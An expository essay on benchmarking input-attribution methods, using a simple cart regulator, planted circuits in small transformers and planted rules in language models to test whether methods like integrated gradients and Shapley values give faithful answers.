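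Large networks also have more redundant inputs, like the cart's two identical position sensors. Training can divide the weight between such inputs in any way. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under these conditions no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair). One training run may rely mostly on the first sensor and another mostly on the second. A ranking that is the same for both runs must be wrong about one of them or leave the sensors tied. This is a problem for anyone who wants to say which sensor matters across training runs, but a benchmark that tests one frozen policy can still have a faithful answer.

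Some inputs have an effect only in combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that giving each input its own attribution can fail even for very simple functions of a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing to groups instead. For example, a safety interlock might output 1 only if ten switches are all on. When all ten are on, turning off one switch lowers the output by 1, and so does turning off all of them. If each switch gets an attribution of 1, the attributions predict a drop of 10 for the whole group, and if each gets 0.1, they predict a drop of only 0.1 for a single switch. Giving the group a single attribution of 1 avoids this conflict.

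*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that layer normalisation and attention, two standard components of transformers, prevent layer-wise relevance propagation from conserving total relevance as it passes back through the network. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values doesn't change the result. Gradient times input across this step therefore sums to zero, whatever the output. The usual fix holds the normalisation statistics and attention weights constant, so it explains the network given its current attention pattern. A controller made of two rectified units has neither layer normalisation nor attention, so it can't test the problem or the fix.

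Finally, the gradient of a large network can change abruptly. Lee and colleagues include a unit test for this, using the function max(0, x − 100). At x = 100, a tiny increase in x barely changes the output but switches the gradient from 0 to 1. A large network can have many such bends close together, which weakens the gradient's advantage on local questions.

### Does a failure on a simple controller carry over?

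A common defence of simple tests is that they can at least rule methods out. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *InterpBench* for methods that look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. They planted known circuits in small transformers and argue that a method that can't find them won't give faithful results on the largest language models. They call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", although a small network that performs a single task is closer to an easy case.

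Some failures on simple controllers do carry over to large networks. Software that reverses the sign of an attribution on the cart will reverse it on any network. Guided backpropagation, which failed on the two-unit regulator, treats negative gradients the same way in every network.

A method's failure may not carry over either. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did poorly. The researchers found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks followed the planted circuit perfectly on the validation data. A variant that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, was statistically indistinguishable from the best method. The plain version might do better on a network with ordinary training.

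Chaszczewicz describes a similar ambiguity in the weight-randomisation test. An attribution map may stay much the same after the weights are randomised because of the network's architecture and the particular task, so failing the test doesn't prove that the method ignores weights in general.

A tester can find out whether a failure is peculiar to the simple case by changing only the suspected cause. On the cart at (4, −1), gradient times input assigns zero to both readings. Raising the motor's limit from 1 to 3 restores the correct contributions, so saturation caused the failure. Whether the failure matters elsewhere depends on how often other policies saturate, and Seyde and colleagues found that trained policies often use extreme actions. For the planted circuits, the equivalent experiment would be to stop training slightly earlier and see whether the gradient-based method gives correct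 attributions again.

### Making the test harder one step at a time

Testers can also approach large networks gradually, adding one complication per step so that a drop in the score has only one possible cause. The benchmark by Lee and colleagues offers material for this. Its networks range from a weighted sum to arbitrary logical formulas, and it supplies trained counterparts of the hand-built ones. One of its models has inputs that cancel the effect of others, which is easy to copy on the cart. Add a limit switch s that cuts off the motor when s = 1:

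u = −(1 − s)Kx

At (2, −1) with the switch on, the force is zero. Relative to a cart at rest on the target with the switch off, the attributions are:

| Method | Position | Velocity | Switch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | −1 | +0.866 | +0.134 | 0 |
| Occlusion, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | +0.268 | 0.268 |

Methods that agreed on the regulator disagree once a single input is added. The first row satisfies completeness, but an engineer who wants to know why the motor is off would prefer the second.

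Another step is to render the state as an image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does something similar for classifiers. It places six kinds of geometric shape on cluttered pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and uses each shape's outline as the reference attribution. It assumes that the trained classifier relies on the shape and not the background.

The cart's outline may be the wrong standard for judging attributions for a controller. Suppose a row of pixels represents the track, with the pixel at the cart's position set to 1 and the rest to 0. A network that multiplies each pixel by its position, adds the results and flips the sign computes u = −x₁ exactly. If the cart is at 2 metres and the reference picture is black, the lit pixel gets an attribution of −2 and the others get zero. If the reference picture shows the cart at 1 metre, the lit pixel still gets −2, but the dark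 pixel at 1 metre gets +1 because the cart is not there. A score based on the cart's outline would count that correct attribution as an error.

As tasks get harder, we eventually run out of known correct controllers to test against. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 simple policies, such as linear laws, decision trees and small networks, to imitate expert networks. The simple policies almost always matched the expert on classic control tasks, but on average they fell well short on simulated robots and on Atari games with lists of objects as inputs. We can write a distilled policy's formula into a test network as the known answer, but on the harder tasks that policy would often perform much worse than the expert.

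### Planting a rule in a larger network

The remaining option is to keep the rule simple and enlarge the network around it. Tracr can compile a written algorithm directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow the same algorithms internally. During training, they ran the network on one input, replaced one component's activations with those from another input, and penalised any difference between the network's output and the output the algorithm predicts. They did the same for components outside the circuit meant to implement the algorithm, where a replacement should not change the output.

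The same procedure could plant a regulator, with one group of units carrying position and another carrying velocity. Suppose the network runs at position 2 and velocity −1, but the position units' activations are replaced with those from a run at position 5 and velocity 3. The force should change from −0.268 to −5 + 1.732 = −3.268. Replacing the activation of any unit outside the two groups should leave the force at −0.268.

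InterpBench contains 86 such networks, and the main evaluation used 16 of them. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks, which relied partly on circuits identified by hand, had found little difference between the two. These scores concern components inside a network, so they don't rank input attribution methods, but they suggest that testing on more networks with known circuits can settle a comparison left unresolved by a few tasks with disputed circuits.

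The planted answers aren't perfect. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping in activations from other inputs, some components outside the planted circuit affected the output. They note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) uses much larger networks. They are language models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single pass. The benchmark has 86 cases with planted logical rules. For rules in which either of two triggers is sufficient, KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 57.1 to 82.1 per cent of cases when applied to the probability. When applied to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), it recovered the interaction in 89.3 to 100 per cent of cases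 from the same model runs. For rules that required both triggers, the two versions performed about equally well.

Saturation is again the likely reason. If one trigger gives a logit of 3 and both give 9, removing one trigger lowers the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.953. The failure in probability space therefore came from the choice of output, as it does when a tester explains the clipped force instead of the controller's unclipped output. Logits can also hide a rule. If the logit is −3 when neither trigger is present, each trigger adds exactly 6, and the interaction on the logit scale is zero.

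A rule stated to a language model is also a weaker guarantee than one trained into its components, because the model may not follow it. The tester has to check that the model followed the rule in each case before blaming the attribution method, just as one checks an imitator against the regulator.

Even the networks in InterpBench are very small and carry out only one algorithm each, whereas a large policy may use the same units for several purposes. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in one network. For control, this could be a network that runs several known regulators and has an extra input to select one of them. The unselected regulators would then be inert computations inside the network, in addition to its inert inputs.
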